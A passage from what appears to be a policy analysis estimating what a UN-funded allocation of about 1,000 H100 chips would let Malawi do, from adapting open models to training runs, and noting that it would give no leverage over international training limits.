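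If the UN raised its $3 billion and divided it equally among the roughly 740 million people in low-income countries, Malawi's share would be about $89 million. This would pay for the chips for four years at the lowest price or ten months at the highest.

With 1,000 H100s, 125 teams could each have an eight-chip server all year, enough to adapt open models for uses such as Chichewa speech recognition or crop advice. The chips could also run a model for the public. If each server produced 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, ran at half capacity and used 500 tokens per answer, the whole cluster could give about 54 million answers a day. That is more than two for every Malawian, though most people there are not online.

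The cluster could train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 from scratch in about ten weeks if nobody else used the chips. A model of GPT-4's size would take 16 months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six years, so the cluster could not produce a frontier model.

The chips would give Malawi access to compute for as long as the contract lasted. Malawian researchers could test published models, but would be no better able to tell whether American or Chinese developers were obeying a training limit. Malawi would also gain no say over the limit. The chips would probably be abroad and subject to another government's law.
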